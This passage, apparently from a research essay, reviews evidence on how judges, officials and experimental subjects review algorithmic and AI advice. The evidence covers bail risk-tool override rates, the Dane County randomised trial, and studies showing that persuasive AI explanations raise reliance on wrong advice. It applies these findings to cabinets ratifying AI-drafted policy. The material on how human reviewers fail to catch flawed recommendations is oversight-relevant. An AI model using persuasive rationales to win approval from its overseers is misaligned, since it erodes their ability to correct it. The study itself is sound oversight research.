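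Some of the judges habitually ordered a report after every trial, some only in serious cases, and some almost never. Suppose the form suggests a report in 60 cases out of 100. A judge who always orders one would have an override rate of 40%, and a judge who never does would have a rate of 60%. An auditor might conclude from these rates that both judges were using independent judgment, even though neither had looked at the form.

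Ignoring a risk tool is arguably a less serious failure than rubber-stamping, because the judge still has to choose a sentence and may do so with great care. The judges in Pennsylvania also had reasons for their lack of interest. After years of public criticism, the commission had removed the risk score from what judges see, and over half of the judges said they would have preferred other information, such as how different sentences affect reoffending. A ratifying body that doesn't read what it receives is in a worse position. Its members have not worked out an answer of their own, so inattention will usually mean approval. The Pennsylvania finding applies more directly to a cabinet that receives an AI system's analysis alongside a ministry's proposal, since ministers can ignore the analysis and still debate the proposal.

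Other judges use risk scores selectively. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2024), Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts, about 44% of those who handled pretrial hearings there. One judge said they went straight to the score when there was no time to read the file. Another admitted sometimes citing the score to justify releasing someone a victim wanted locked up. When a score was politically inconvenient, judges would announce a decision "despite" it.

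Esthappan explains the direction of overrides by arguing that harsh ones are politically safe. If a judge releases somebody against a tool's advice and that person commits a violent crime, the story may be on the news the next day, whereas nobody finds out if a judge jails somebody who would have caused no trouble. This may also help explain the lopsided New York figures, although none of Esthappan's courts was in the Northeast. Ministers face a similar imbalance, but it may push them towards approval, because they can blame the AI system for a bad recommendation they approved but not for a good one they overruled.

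### Overrides before the judge sees the case

The recommendation a judge receives may already differ from the algorithm's. In many American courts, pretrial officers interview defendants, fill in the risk tool and write a report for the judge. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in this process, including officers, supervisors, data analysts and public defenders, and visited eight jurisdictions. Most of the interviews were in Virginia, where an officer can formally override the tool's recommendation by giving the court a written reason.

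Under Virginia's state guidelines, officers should override no more than 15% of recommendations. Some officers got around the limit by formally accepting the recommendation and adding a written comment on the defendant's circumstances that nudged the judge toward a different decision. One officer described revisiting the answers on employment and drug use in borderline cases to see whether changing them would change the result. Such changes can be hard to distinguish from ordinary scoring because the definitions are loose. Two officers in the same agency gave Riley different thresholds for counting someone as employed, 20 and 30 hours of work a week.

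Fear of blame was a common reason for formal overrides. One officer recommended against bail in rape cases regardless of the tool's advice, and preferred to "let the judge override me" so that the pretrial office would not be blamed for a later crime. Another officer thought nobody should override the tool.

These earlier changes can distort the judge's override rate in either direction. In an invented example, a tool recommends release for 100 defendants, and officers change 12 of those recommendations to detention before the judge sees them. The judge follows the officers in all 12 cases and rejects 2 of the other 88 recommendations. The judge's override rate is 2% when measured against the officers' reports. The court departed from the tool's original output in 14% of cases, but the judge initiated only 2 of those 14 departures.

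Now suppose the judge disagrees with the officers and releases all 12. The judge's override rate rises to 14%, although in those 12 cases the judge reached the same answer as the algorithm. An auditor without the algorithm's original output would conclude that the judge had disagreed with the algorithm.

More people handle a government proposal than a bail report. Civil servants may correct, soften or drop an AI's draft before any minister sees it. A cabinet could therefore approve everything it receives even though officials had already rejected a third of the AI's recommendations. Those rejections would be reassuring about the process as a whole, though the cabinet's own vote might still add nothing. The process could also fail if officials removed sound but unpopular recommendations.

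### What to publish with an override rate

Any published override rate should be accompanied by the severity of the cases, because a change in the mix of cases can change the rate even if nobody behaves differently. Take 100 recommendations to release people in New York, 30 in violent felony cases and 70 in misdemeanour cases. At the citywide rates, judges would override about 33 of them. If only 10 were violent felony cases and 90 were misdemeanours, they would override about 22. A ratifying body could make its own rate easier to interpret by reporting major policies separately from routine items and saying whether it counts a changed date as an amendment.

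The New York and VioGén figures show why the direction of overrides matters. A cabinet could record whether its changes made a proposal cheaper or more expensive, stricter or looser, even though policy proposals aren't labelled "release" or "detain". If every change went the same way, the AI system might have a bias that ministers are correcting, or ministers might have one of their own. A publisher should also disclose any direction in which reviewers cannot change a recommendation.

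A three-year average can hide changes in how often judges follow advice. From 2021 to 2023, the rate at which Queens judges followed advice to release fell from 38% to 27% in violent felony cases and from 50% to 40% in nonviolent ones, while the citywide rates fell by 1 and 4 percentage points. Goh and colleagues could not establish the cause. Publishing the dates of changes to the system, the rules and the reviewing staff alongside the trend would help, because a sudden shift that coincides with no such change most needs explaining.

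Comparing reviewers' individual override rates shows whether overriding is a shared practice or limited to a few people. If ten reviewers each handle 100 recommendations, an overall override rate of 3% could mean that each refuses three, or that one refuses thirty and the others none. In the second case, the safeguard is lost whenever that one reviewer is away. A cabinet that votes as a group has no individual rates to compare, but it could record which ministers or committees raised the objections that led to changes.

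The publisher should also report the forms, written reasons and superior's approval needed to refuse a recommendation, and any target or cap on refusals. Requiring reasons helps others check whether a refusal was sound, but Poland and Virginia required them only from people who disagreed with the computer. Asking for a short reason for both approvals and refusals, at least on a random sample of decisions, would make the effort more equal and leave some record of why people approved.

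## Court studies that measure what the recommendation changed

An override rate measures how often officials depart from advice, but not what they would have decided without it. To find that out, researchers need comparable cases in which the official did not see the advice. Several studies of American bail decisions have come close to making this comparison, one of them by randomising which hearings included a recommendation. In these studies, recommendations changed some decisions, and judges who overruled an algorithm were often wrong to do so.

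### The Dane County trial

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, Dane County in Wisconsin ran a randomized trial with a research group from Harvard Law School. At a person's first hearing after arrest, a court commissioner (whom the researchers call a judge) chooses between a signature bond, which lets the person leave without paying, and cash bail, which requires a deposit. A formula called the Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to rate the risk that the person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A second formula turns those ratings into a recommendation. The judge received the ratings and the recommendation in a randomly chosen half of the hearings.

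The researchers could also calculate the recommendation for hearings where the judge did not receive it, which let them measure blind agreement. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) gives the counts for 1,891 first arrests.

| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Advice and decision both signature bond | 510 | 543 |
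| Advice and decision both cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Advice cash bail, decision signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| Advice signature bond, decision cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Total | 943 | 948 |
| Decisions that match the advice | 659 (69.9%) | 716 (75.5%) |

The recommendation's influence is therefore 75.5% minus 69.9%, or 5.6 percentage points. The standard error is 2.0 points, so the true figure is probably between about 2 and 10 points.

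The right-hand column shows judges following the advice three times in four, but most of that agreement would have happened without the advice. Some of it is expected by chance, because there are only two options and both the judge and the formula usually chose a signature bond. If each had picked at random at their usual rates, they would still have agreed about 57% of the time. An auditor who had only that column might therefore wrongly conclude that the judges relied heavily on the advice.

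Comparing totals can hide a recommendation's effect. Judges set cash bail in 25.2% of cases without the recommendation and 25.6% with it, so a study of the overall rate would have found almost no effect. The recommendation mostly changed which defendants had to pay. Seeing the advice raised judges' agreement with it by about 8 percentage points when it was cash bail and about 3 when it was a signature bond, though the difference between the two could be due to chance.

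The 5.6 points may understate how much the advice mattered. It is a net figure, which could mean that the recommendation moved judges towards it in 8% of cases and away from it in 2.4%. The same judges also decided cases with and without the recommendation, so they may have learned what the formula tends to recommend and applied that when they couldn't see it. But the prosecution and defence lawyers received the assessment whenever the judge did, so some of the measured influence may have come from their arguments rather than the judge's own reading.

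### Whether the decisions improved

To tell whether the advice helped, the researchers had to count mistakes. They could identify decisions that were too lenient from the new arrests and missed hearings in court records. But they couldn't see which decisions were too harsh, because nobody knows what a person who got cash bail would have done on a signature bond (the selective labels problem).

Randomisation lets researchers measure the recommendation's effect on needlessly harsh decisions without filling in the missing outcomes. Since chance decided which hearings included the recommendation, both groups should have about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. In an invented example, each group has 1,000 people. Without the recommendation, judges give signature bonds to 600 people who then stay out of trouble. With it, that number falls to 580. The other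 20 must be among the people who got cash bail, so the recommendation caused 20 more needlessly harsh decisions. This is true whether 700 or 800 people in each group would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond.

Now suppose that the number of people who got a signature bond and then committed a crime fell from 150 to 140. The recommendation prevented 10 mistakes and caused 20, so it added 10 mistakes per 1,000 cases. This method measures how the recommendation changes the number of mistakes, but not the total number judges make. It also assumes that the recommendation affects people only through the judge's decision. A judge who told someone about their high risk score might frighten them into behaving better, which would distort the comparison.

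In the real data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in either kind of mistake. Judges also did not get better at choosing which recommendations to reject. Even the best rule the researchers found for deciding when to show judges the recommendation would have prevented only about one mistake per 100 cases.

Those results use interim data from about 40% of the cases in the trial. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final results, which were similar. The assessment clearly affected some decisions. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the judge had the assessment and 58% when the judge did not. In most of the cases that made up the difference, judges set cash bail of $500 or less instead. But the share of all people who committed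 a new crime before their case ended was almost the same, at 28% with the assessment and 27% without. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial disparities did not change significantly.

Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The scores were poor at separating risky people from safe ones in Dane County, and bail seemed to make little difference. They estimate that only about 5% of people would misbehave on a signature bond but not with cash bail, so even perfect advice could not have prevented much misconduct. An auditor should therefore be cautious about judging reviewers by results, because if a policy has little effect on the outcome, careful and careless approval of it will lead to similar results.

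The trial shows that these judges did not rubber-stamp the formula's recommendations. They rejected about a quarter of those they saw, and they usually reached the recommended answer without help. Whether they could tell good recommendations from bad ones is much less clear.

### Comparing judges with an algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tested that ability more directly, using 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. For each defendant, the judges received a report with two risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, the opposite of the pattern in New York's violent felony cases. The overall override rate was only 18% because the algorithm recommended detention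 in about 16% of cases.

A judge might override the algorithm because she wants to release more or fewer people than its designers did, or because she disagrees about which people are risky. Only disagreements about who is risky test whether she can spot a bad recommendation. To isolate them, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80% of defendants, and 20% of those she releases miss court or are arrested again. The comparison has three steps:

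1. Rank all defendants by risk score and find the cutoff that puts 80% of them below it. These are the people the algorithm would release if it were exactly as lenient as the judge.
2. Estimate how many people below the cutoff would miss court or be arrested again if judges released all of them. Some outcomes are missing because judges detained some of these people. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random within each shift, so different judges saw similar people. Suppose that judges who release 85% of the people below the cutoff see a misconduct rate of 15% among those they release, and judges who release 95% see a rate of 17%. Extending that line to 100% gives an estimate of 18%.
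3. Compare the judge's 20% with the algorithm's 18%. Her disagreements about who is risky have made the misconduct rate 2 points worse.

Angelova and colleagues compared judges with the algorithm across all the judges' release rates and corrected for chance variation between judges. On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the algorithm had released the same number of people. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges made override decisions that were no better than random.

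The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a high override rate is not evidence of good judgment.

The better judges seem to have made better use of facts the algorithm did not have. The worse ones gave too much weight to details that predict little, such as an out-of-state address. They also overreacted to unrelated events. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent felony while on pretrial release, they released fewer of the other defendants. A chart in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) shows a drop of about 12 percentage points two work periods later.

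These results depend on the estimate in step 2. Without it, one would have to allow that the detained people might all have behaved well or all have behaved badly, and the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. The estimate is more credible because Angelova and colleagues got similar answers from several ways of extending the line, and because many judges released nearly everyone below most of the cutoffs, so the line does not have to extend far.

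The results also depend on judges having only one legitimate aim. A judge who releases a risky defendant because the defendant has young children at home would count as making a mistake. The law in this city requires judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so it is fair to assess their decisions by that standard, but some of the departures may not be errors of prediction. The researchers found similar results across types of misconduct and groups of defendants, which makes it less likely that other aims explain the gap.

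Even with about 600 cases per judge, the estimates were too imprecise to reliably identify the good judges. The study can support the claim that about 10% of the judges beat the algorithm, but a court could not safely use it to decide whose overrides to trust.

### Recommendations without new information

Advice usually combines a prediction with a recommendation, and an official may respond to either. Kentucky introduced them at different times. Judges could already see whether a defendant's predicted risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new policy added a recommendation not to set money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. The method for calculating risk stayed the same.

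Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared how decisions changed for low- and moderate-risk people, who got the new recommendation, and for high-risk people, who did not. Decisions not to set money bail rose by about 50% for the low and moderate groups relative to the high-risk group. That figure overstates the effect of the recommendation, because the policy also required judges to consider the risk level, which Albright estimated they had previously used in only about 80% of cases. After allowing for this, the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the border between moderate and high risk.

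A further check covered people charged with misdemeanours who had no previous convictions, missed court dates or other risk factors. Any judge could see that they were low risk, so the risk level gave the judge no new information. Lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points for this group.

Albright argues that a recommendation makes mistakes less damaging to the judge. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the judge can say that the official recommendation was to release. The data fit that explanation but do not rule out others. For example, judges may have read the recommendation as a signal of what the state's officials wanted and followed it for that reason.

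Either way, these judges may have changed their decisions without changing their minds about the case, as a minister might approve a proposal because they are afraid to refuse it. The influence was not necessarily harmful in Kentucky, since judges may have been setting money bail for low-risk people mainly to protect themselves. But an unwise recommendation would offer the same protection.

The Kentucky study also suggests a more precise test than the one in Dane County, where judges saw either the whole assessment or none of it. Giving some reviewers the analysis without the recommendation would separate the effect of the information from the effect of being told what to do.

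### Judges who follow advice more often

Another approach compares judges who follow advice to different degrees. In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) found that 15% of judges followed advice to release less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed it more than 70% of the time. Judges with high rates of following the advice released more than three times as many defendants as judges with low rates, but defendants assigned to the two groups had the same recidivism rate. Racial disparities in detention were also smaller among judges who followed the advice more.

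The recidivism figure avoids the selective labels problem because it covers everyone assigned to a judge, including the people the judge detained. If the two groups of judges had comparable cases, the stricter judges detained many people without measurably improving public safety.

It is harder to tell what this shows about the advice because, as in the Bronx, some judges may agree with advice to release simply because they are lenient. Anwar and colleagues conclude that if judges who rarely follow the advice followed it more, they could release more people without endangering the public. That seems plausible, but telling those judges to be more lenient might work just as well. The study is stronger evidence that strictness achieved little than that reading the recommendation helped judges.

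### Why the Dane County and mid-Atlantic results differ

The formula alone did worse than the judges in Dane County, while the algorithm alone did better than most judges in the mid-Atlantic city. This difference affects how to interpret an override rate, because reviewers are more likely to be right when they reject advice from a tool that performs worse than they do.

Much of the conflict comes from how the researchers made the comparison. Ben-Michael and colleagues assessed the formula's actual recommendations, which were stricter than the judges' decisions. In hearings where judges did not see the advice, the formula recommended cash bail for 36% of people and the judges set it for 25%. A stricter formula will almost inevitably be needlessly harsh more often, even if it ranks people accurately by risk. Angelova and colleagues removed differences in strictness by comparing the judges and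 the algorithm at equal release rates. The Dane County formula might have done better with a more lenient threshold.

Whether the formula's strictness counts against it depends partly on how bad one considers an unnecessary demand for cash bail. The journal version of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) compares that error with giving a signature bond to someone who then commits a new crime. The data favour the judges over the formula if the unnecessary demand is at least 1.78 times as bad. Below that ratio, the data do not clearly favour either, even at 0.01, the lowest ratio tested.

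The quality of the scores probably explains some of the rest. In Dane County, people with high and low scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. The mid-Atlantic city built its algorithm from its own records and updated it several times, and its scores predicted misconduct about as well as a more sophisticated machine-learning model. The judges' working conditions may also have contributed. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges generally decided from the written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes and which the prosecutor almost never attended.

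The two results are therefore compatible, and neither supports a general rule about whether people should defer to algorithms. How judges compared with an algorithm in one of these places does not show whether a government's ministers are better or worse than its AI system. The government would have to test both on its own decisions, at a comparable level of caution.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also tried a language model, Llama 3, in place of the formula. Given the same facts about each person, Llama 3, like the formula, chose cash bail unnecessarily more often than the judges did. Llama 3 is old by late-2026 standards and had only a short list of facts, so this result is a poor guide to what current systems could do with a full case file.

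### From bail to policy

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on risk assessment tools in criminal courts and concluded that the tools have had at most modest effects on judges' decisions. They found that judges frequently overrode the tools, and they found no evidence that judges relied on them too much. Comparisons of human and machine predictions gave mixed results.

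That is some reassurance for people who expect officials to defer to any computer, but the evidence is limited. Dane County is the only randomised field trial in the review, and more than half of the 22 studies in one earlier meta-analysis had a serious risk of bias. The Kentucky effect also seems too large to call modest. More importantly, judges may override many recommendations and still miss the bad ones, and the mid-Atlantic results suggest that many judges were poor at spotting them.

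The tools in these studies were also quite weak. Researchers often measure accuracy by pairing a person who went on to offend with one who did not, and checking how often the tool gives the offender the higher score. Random guessing would get 50%, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of pretrial tools that found results from 64% to 73%. Most of the tools are simple formulas that add points for age and criminal record. Judges had good reason to be sceptical of them, and may be less sceptical of a system that is usually right and can write a persuasive argument for its recommendation.

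Bail is also unusually easy to study, because the law gives judges a narrow aim and researchers can learn the outcome within months or a few years. Angelova and colleagues point out that their approach is harder to apply to sentencing, where judges may legitimately weigh several aims. Policy is harder still, because it may take a decade to learn whether a pension reform worked, and people will disagree about what counts as working. The selective labels problem is also worse, because when a cabinet rejects a reform, researchers have no similar country that was randomly assigned that reform to use as a comparison.

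Influence is easier to measure than accuracy because it doesn't depend on outcomes. A government could give the recommendation to a random half of its reviewers and compare the two groups' choices the same day, even if nobody ever agrees on which choice was right. The main obstacle is the number of decisions needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as Dane County's, a trial would need about 1,000 decisions with the recommendation and 1,000 without. A cabinet that considers 40 AI-prepared proposals a year would take 50 years to make that many. In a single year, it could reliably detect only a very large effect, of around 40 percentage points.

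A cabinet could get more data by asking each minister to record a provisional choice before the meeting, with half of them seeing the recommendation first. Twenty ministers considering 40 proposals a year would produce 800 choices. The ministers would have to avoid discussing the proposal beforehand, and the results would measure their individual opinions, which could change during the cabinet's debate. Agencies that make many routine decisions, such as granting licences or approving local plans, could run a trial much more like Dane County's.

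A bail judge who doesn't see the recommendation still knows that the options are a signature bond and cash bail, but a minister usually learns the options from the proposal itself. Officials could hide which of three options the AI system prefers and measure how much revealing it changes the vote. But if the system also wrote the three options, ministers who couldn't see its preference would still be choosing from its list, and researchers would count their choices as independent of its advice, however much data they collected.

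## Experiments on people who review AI advice

Researchers in an experiment can choose cases with known answers, so they can tell which recommendations were wrong, which was mostly not possible in the bail studies. The experiments still give conflicting results. Law students who checked court filings with an AI assistant caught most of its mistakes, whereas people solving logic puzzles accepted 80% of a chatbot's wrong answers. Much of the difference seems to depend on how easily the reviewer could check the advice.

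### Law students checking default judgments

When a defendant never responds to a lawsuit, the plaintiff can ask the court to rule in their favor by default. Staff at the Los Angeles Superior Court review up to 30,000 such requests in debt collection cases each year, spending about four minutes checking each against more than a dozen legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited a random sample of just over 90 requests. The court had refused none of them over the audited requirements, although six had defects that should have prevented a judgment.

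The team then built an assistant on GPT-4.1, which much stronger models have since replaced. For each requirement, the assistant recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied", explains why, and quotes the passages it relied on, with links to the original pages. After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students reviewed real cases either with or without the assistant and had up to ten minutes per case. Each group completed 204 reviews. Three trained annotators determined the correct answers by majority vote.

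| Requirement | Students alone | Students with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and whether the claim is in time | 78% | 88% | 87% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 94% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 89% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 93% | 92% |
| Evidence that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% | 96% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 98% |
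| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 91% | 93% |

On average, the assistant raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut the time per requirement by 26%. Only the gains in the first three rows were statistically significant.

Accuracy is a poor test of rubber-stamping here because only about 6% of the requirements were defective. A student who marked everything "satisfied" without opening the files would have scored 94%, the same as the average student with AI and better than the average student without it. It is more informative to look at how many defects students caught and how many sound items they wrongly rejected. These rates were calculated by adding up the figures that Worledge and colleagues give for each requirement. Students alone caught about 75% of the defects and wrongly rejected about 11% of the sound items. With AI, they caught about 84% and wrongly rejected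 about 6%. The sample contained few defects, and some of the changes in catch rate reflect only one or two court cases.

About 7% of the assistant's recommendations were wrong. Students who saw these recommendations corrected most of them, but students who reviewed the same items without AI got slightly more of them right. The gap directly measures automation bias, because the evidence was in the file and other students had found it. The students who saw AI advice gained more from correct advice than they lost from wrong advice.

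The students worked under favourable conditions, with a checklist, more than twice as much time per case as court staff, and quotations they could click on to check most recommendations. A cabinet could ask for the same kind of citation when an AI system makes a claim about a statute or a budget line. Citations would help much less with a forecast, because the right answer isn't in the file.

### AI that lists objections

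An AI system can also point out problems and leave the reviewer to confirm them. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla et al., 2026) tested this arrangement at a company that generates video advertisements. Reviewers checked whether each scene in 60 advertisements showed the product correctly. With the AI's findings on screen, they marked the product wrong in 58% of scenes. Two reviewers who later saw the same advertisements without the findings marked it wrong in 26%. One of the two reviewed them both ways, two weeks apart, and marked the product wrong in 57% of scenes with the findings and 19% without.

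The AI probably helped people see some defects they would otherwise have missed. But reviewers accepted 75% of its findings, while only 46% of its product flags were correct when separate labellers checked other scenes without seeing its output. These figures may be compatible, because the reviewed advertisements probably had more defects than the labelled scenes. Agarwaal and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the acceptance was excessive trust. People can follow advice to refuse as uncritically as advice to approve, so a government that gave ministers an AI critic might see refusals double without learning whether the ministers' judgment had improved.

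### Whether explanations inform or persuade

Regulators often want AI systems to explain their recommendations so that people can review them properly. In a field experiment by Harvard Business School and other universities, 228 evaluators screened 48 early-stage proposals for a social innovation competition and made 3,002 decisions. Some worked alone, some saw an AI recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

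*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports that evaluators with AI were "19% more likely" to agree with its recommendations, especially when it advised rejection. The 19% seems to mean percentage points. The technology company Okoone describes a later version of the paper in *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*. By its account, evaluators agreed with the AI 54% of the time without seeing its advice and about 75% of the time after seeing it, whereas a relative increase of 19% would have raised agreement only to 64%. The advice therefore raised agreement by about 21 points in that account, nearly four times the figure in Dane County.

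The two versions differ on whether the advice helped. In 2025, Lane and colleagues reported that both AI groups made better decisions than evaluators working alone, and that the rationale added no further benefit. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that the later version found an improvement only from recommendations without a rationale. Evaluators who read a rationale were more likely to follow wrong advice to reject, so they rejected more proposals that an expert panel wanted to advance. The panel's opinion is a weaker standard than a missing date in a court file, because reasonable people can disagree about which ideas are promising.

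An explanation that informs people should make them more likely to approve sound proposals and less likely to approve flawed ones. If it only persuades, approval rises for both. Suppose a board approves 90% of sound proposals and 60% of flawed ones without explanations. If explanations change those figures to 95% and 50%, they are informing the board. If the figures become 95% and 80%, the board has become easier to convince. The board would probably feel better informed in both cases.

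Most of the other evidence suggests that written explanations act more like persuasion. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that they did not improve accuracy but made people rely more on the AI, even when it was wrong, according to a summary by ScienceToStartup. In an experiment by Cohen, Kraus and colleagues, people caught 16.2% of an AI's errors when it explained its answer and 37.5% when it gave only an estimate of how likely the answer was to be right. Retellings often make this result sound stronger than it was. The differences between the forms of support narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055), according to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026). The researchers revised the paper, removed the word "persuasion" and concluded that no single form of support works everywhere.

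Explanations can also lead people to override an AI more often without improving their decisions. De-Arteaga, Schoeffer and Kühl asked people to review an AI's guesses about whether short biographies described teachers or professors. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* reports that people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when its explanation highlighted gendered words, but their decisions were no more accurate or fair. They seem to have overridden guesses because the explanation looked suspicious, whether or not the guess was right.

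The default judgment assistant also wrote explanations, and its users did well. A likely reason is that checking a quotation takes less work than searching 55 pages for a date. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes research by Vasconcelos and colleagues, which found that people tend to engage with an explanation when it is simpler than the task. When checking an AI's summary took as much effort as reading the passage, people accepted the summary. People may not engage with a two-page rationale for a pension reform, since checking it properly could take a team of analysts several weeks.

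Some reviewers also prefer not to see the AI's reasons. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, ran an experiment in which people played lenders. Participants were more likely to override the AI when its explanations revealed that it penalised women or non-white borrowers. When their bonuses depended on repayment, they sought the AI's predictions but avoided its explanations. A minister who wants a policy to go ahead might have a similar reason not to read the AI's explanation in the annex.

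### People who get wrong answers

*AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants, who could always decline to answer. The researchers knew that the AI advice was wrong. Access to it reduced "I don't know" responses from 44% to 3% and correct answers from 27% to 9%, according to *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026). Participants' confidence nearly doubled. It made little difference whether they asked for the advice or the researchers displayed it unasked. Rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones made people more cautious, but they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI.

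When no minister knows enough to judge a proposal, a cabinet can send it back for more work, which is its equivalent of answering "I don't know". Ministers may do this less often if an AI system always supplies a finished answer. This is an inference from quiz questions, and the participants did not have to defend their answers to colleagues or voters.

Researchers at the Wharton School used seven logic puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. The first study had 359 participants in a laboratory and 81 online, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender*. *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* (Constantin, 2026) reports 80% acceptance of wrong answers. These puzzles provide better evidence of automation bias than hard factual questions because the participants had all the information they needed to find the mistake.

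An older experiment found the same problem among management consultants, who were given a business task that combined a tricky statistical issue with misleading data. They got it right 84% of the time without AI and 60% to 70% with it, according to an extract from Ethan Mollick's book on Big Think. The researchers had chosen a task that would mislead the AI of the time, so the result doesn't measure how often consultants using AI go wrong in ordinary work.

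### The power to adjust

Letting reviewers change an algorithm's recommendations can make the algorithm more acceptable without improving the decisions. Sele and Chugunova asked 292 students at ETH Zurich to predict how well other people had done on a maths test. The students could get an estimate from either a statistical model or a person. The two estimates were almost identical, and the researchers told the students that the sources were equally accurate on average.

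When the students had to accept the algorithm's estimate unchanged, they chose to use it 66% of the time. Allowing them to adjust it raised this by 7 percentage points. But *Putting a Human in the Loop*, the researchers' summary of the study on Oxford Law Blogs, reports that the adjustments made the predictions less accurate. The students were also less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small ones, and when they did adjust the worst estimates, they changed them by less.

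The power to vote down an AI-made policy may reassure ministers and the public even if ministers use it badly. However, the students saw only short profiles and were not experts in predicting maths scores, so a minister with good staff could do better.

### Better AI and biased AI

An experiment on recruiters gives some support to the theory that better advice reduces effort. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess applicants' maths ability from 44 applications each, with AI advice of varying quality. The applicants' data came from an international test of adult skills (Collins 2024, *Human-AI collaboration*), so Dell'Acqua could compare the recruiters' judgments with real scores.

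Recruiters with the lower-quality AI were less likely to select its recommended candidate automatically, according to the Harvard research institute D3. Mollick writes in Big Think that recruiters with the high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with the low-quality AI or none. This fits the models in which a better AI can leave an organisation worse off, at least until it is accurate enough to make up for reviewers' reduced effort.

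In a European Commission study, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from either an AI programmed to be fair or one that was not. The professionals were equally likely to follow both (EU Policy Lab, 2025), whereas the recruiters had at least responded to how good their AI was in general. The fair AI reduced gender bias, but the professionals' own biases still affected their decisions.

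In an earlier account of the same study, EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". Both accounts can be true, although they sound like opposites, because people who ignore advice, like the judges in Pennsylvania, will agree with good and bad advice equally often.

The professionals may also have had little chance of detecting the bias. If an AI ranks one well-qualified woman below one well-qualified man, the ranking may look reasonable, and the pattern appears only over many decisions. Even careful reviewers are badly placed to find this kind of flaw when they see one case at a time. By contrast, a single policy proposal put to a cabinet can contain the whole pattern. A benefit formula might disadvantage one region, for example, but a minister would need the formula's results by region to see it.

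### Evidence against automation bias

Many of these experiments compare people who have AI advice with people who have none, so they cannot show whether people trust the advice because it comes from a machine. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested this by showing participants the same prediction, attributed to either an algorithm or a human expert, alongside other evidence against following it. They ran three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. Those in the third experiment were civil servants.

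Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the human expert in any of the three experiments. The second experiment did find that people followed advice more readily when it matched stereotypes about a group, whoever gave it. The civil servants did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal had made them more alert. Dutch authorities had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of a discriminatory algorithm.

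These results are good evidence that officials don't defer to computers more than to human experts. They are weaker evidence that officials review advice well, because officials could defer too much to both. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, however, students adjusted the algorithm's estimates less often than almost identical human ones. One possible reason for the difference is that the Dutch civil servants had just seen an algorithm contribute to a national scandal, while the students, who were predicting test scores, had no particular reason to distrust theirs.

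Comparing how ministers treat AI advice and human advice mainly helps a cabinet decide what to fix. If ministers defer to AI more than to their own officials, labelling the source differently or training ministers in AI's weaknesses might help. If they defer to both equally, the problem probably lies in how they review proposals in general and predates the AI system.

### Committees and individuals

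*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared how groups and individuals used AI advice to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Groups relied on the AI more than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong. When groups overturned wrong advice, they were more confident in that decision than individuals who did the same.

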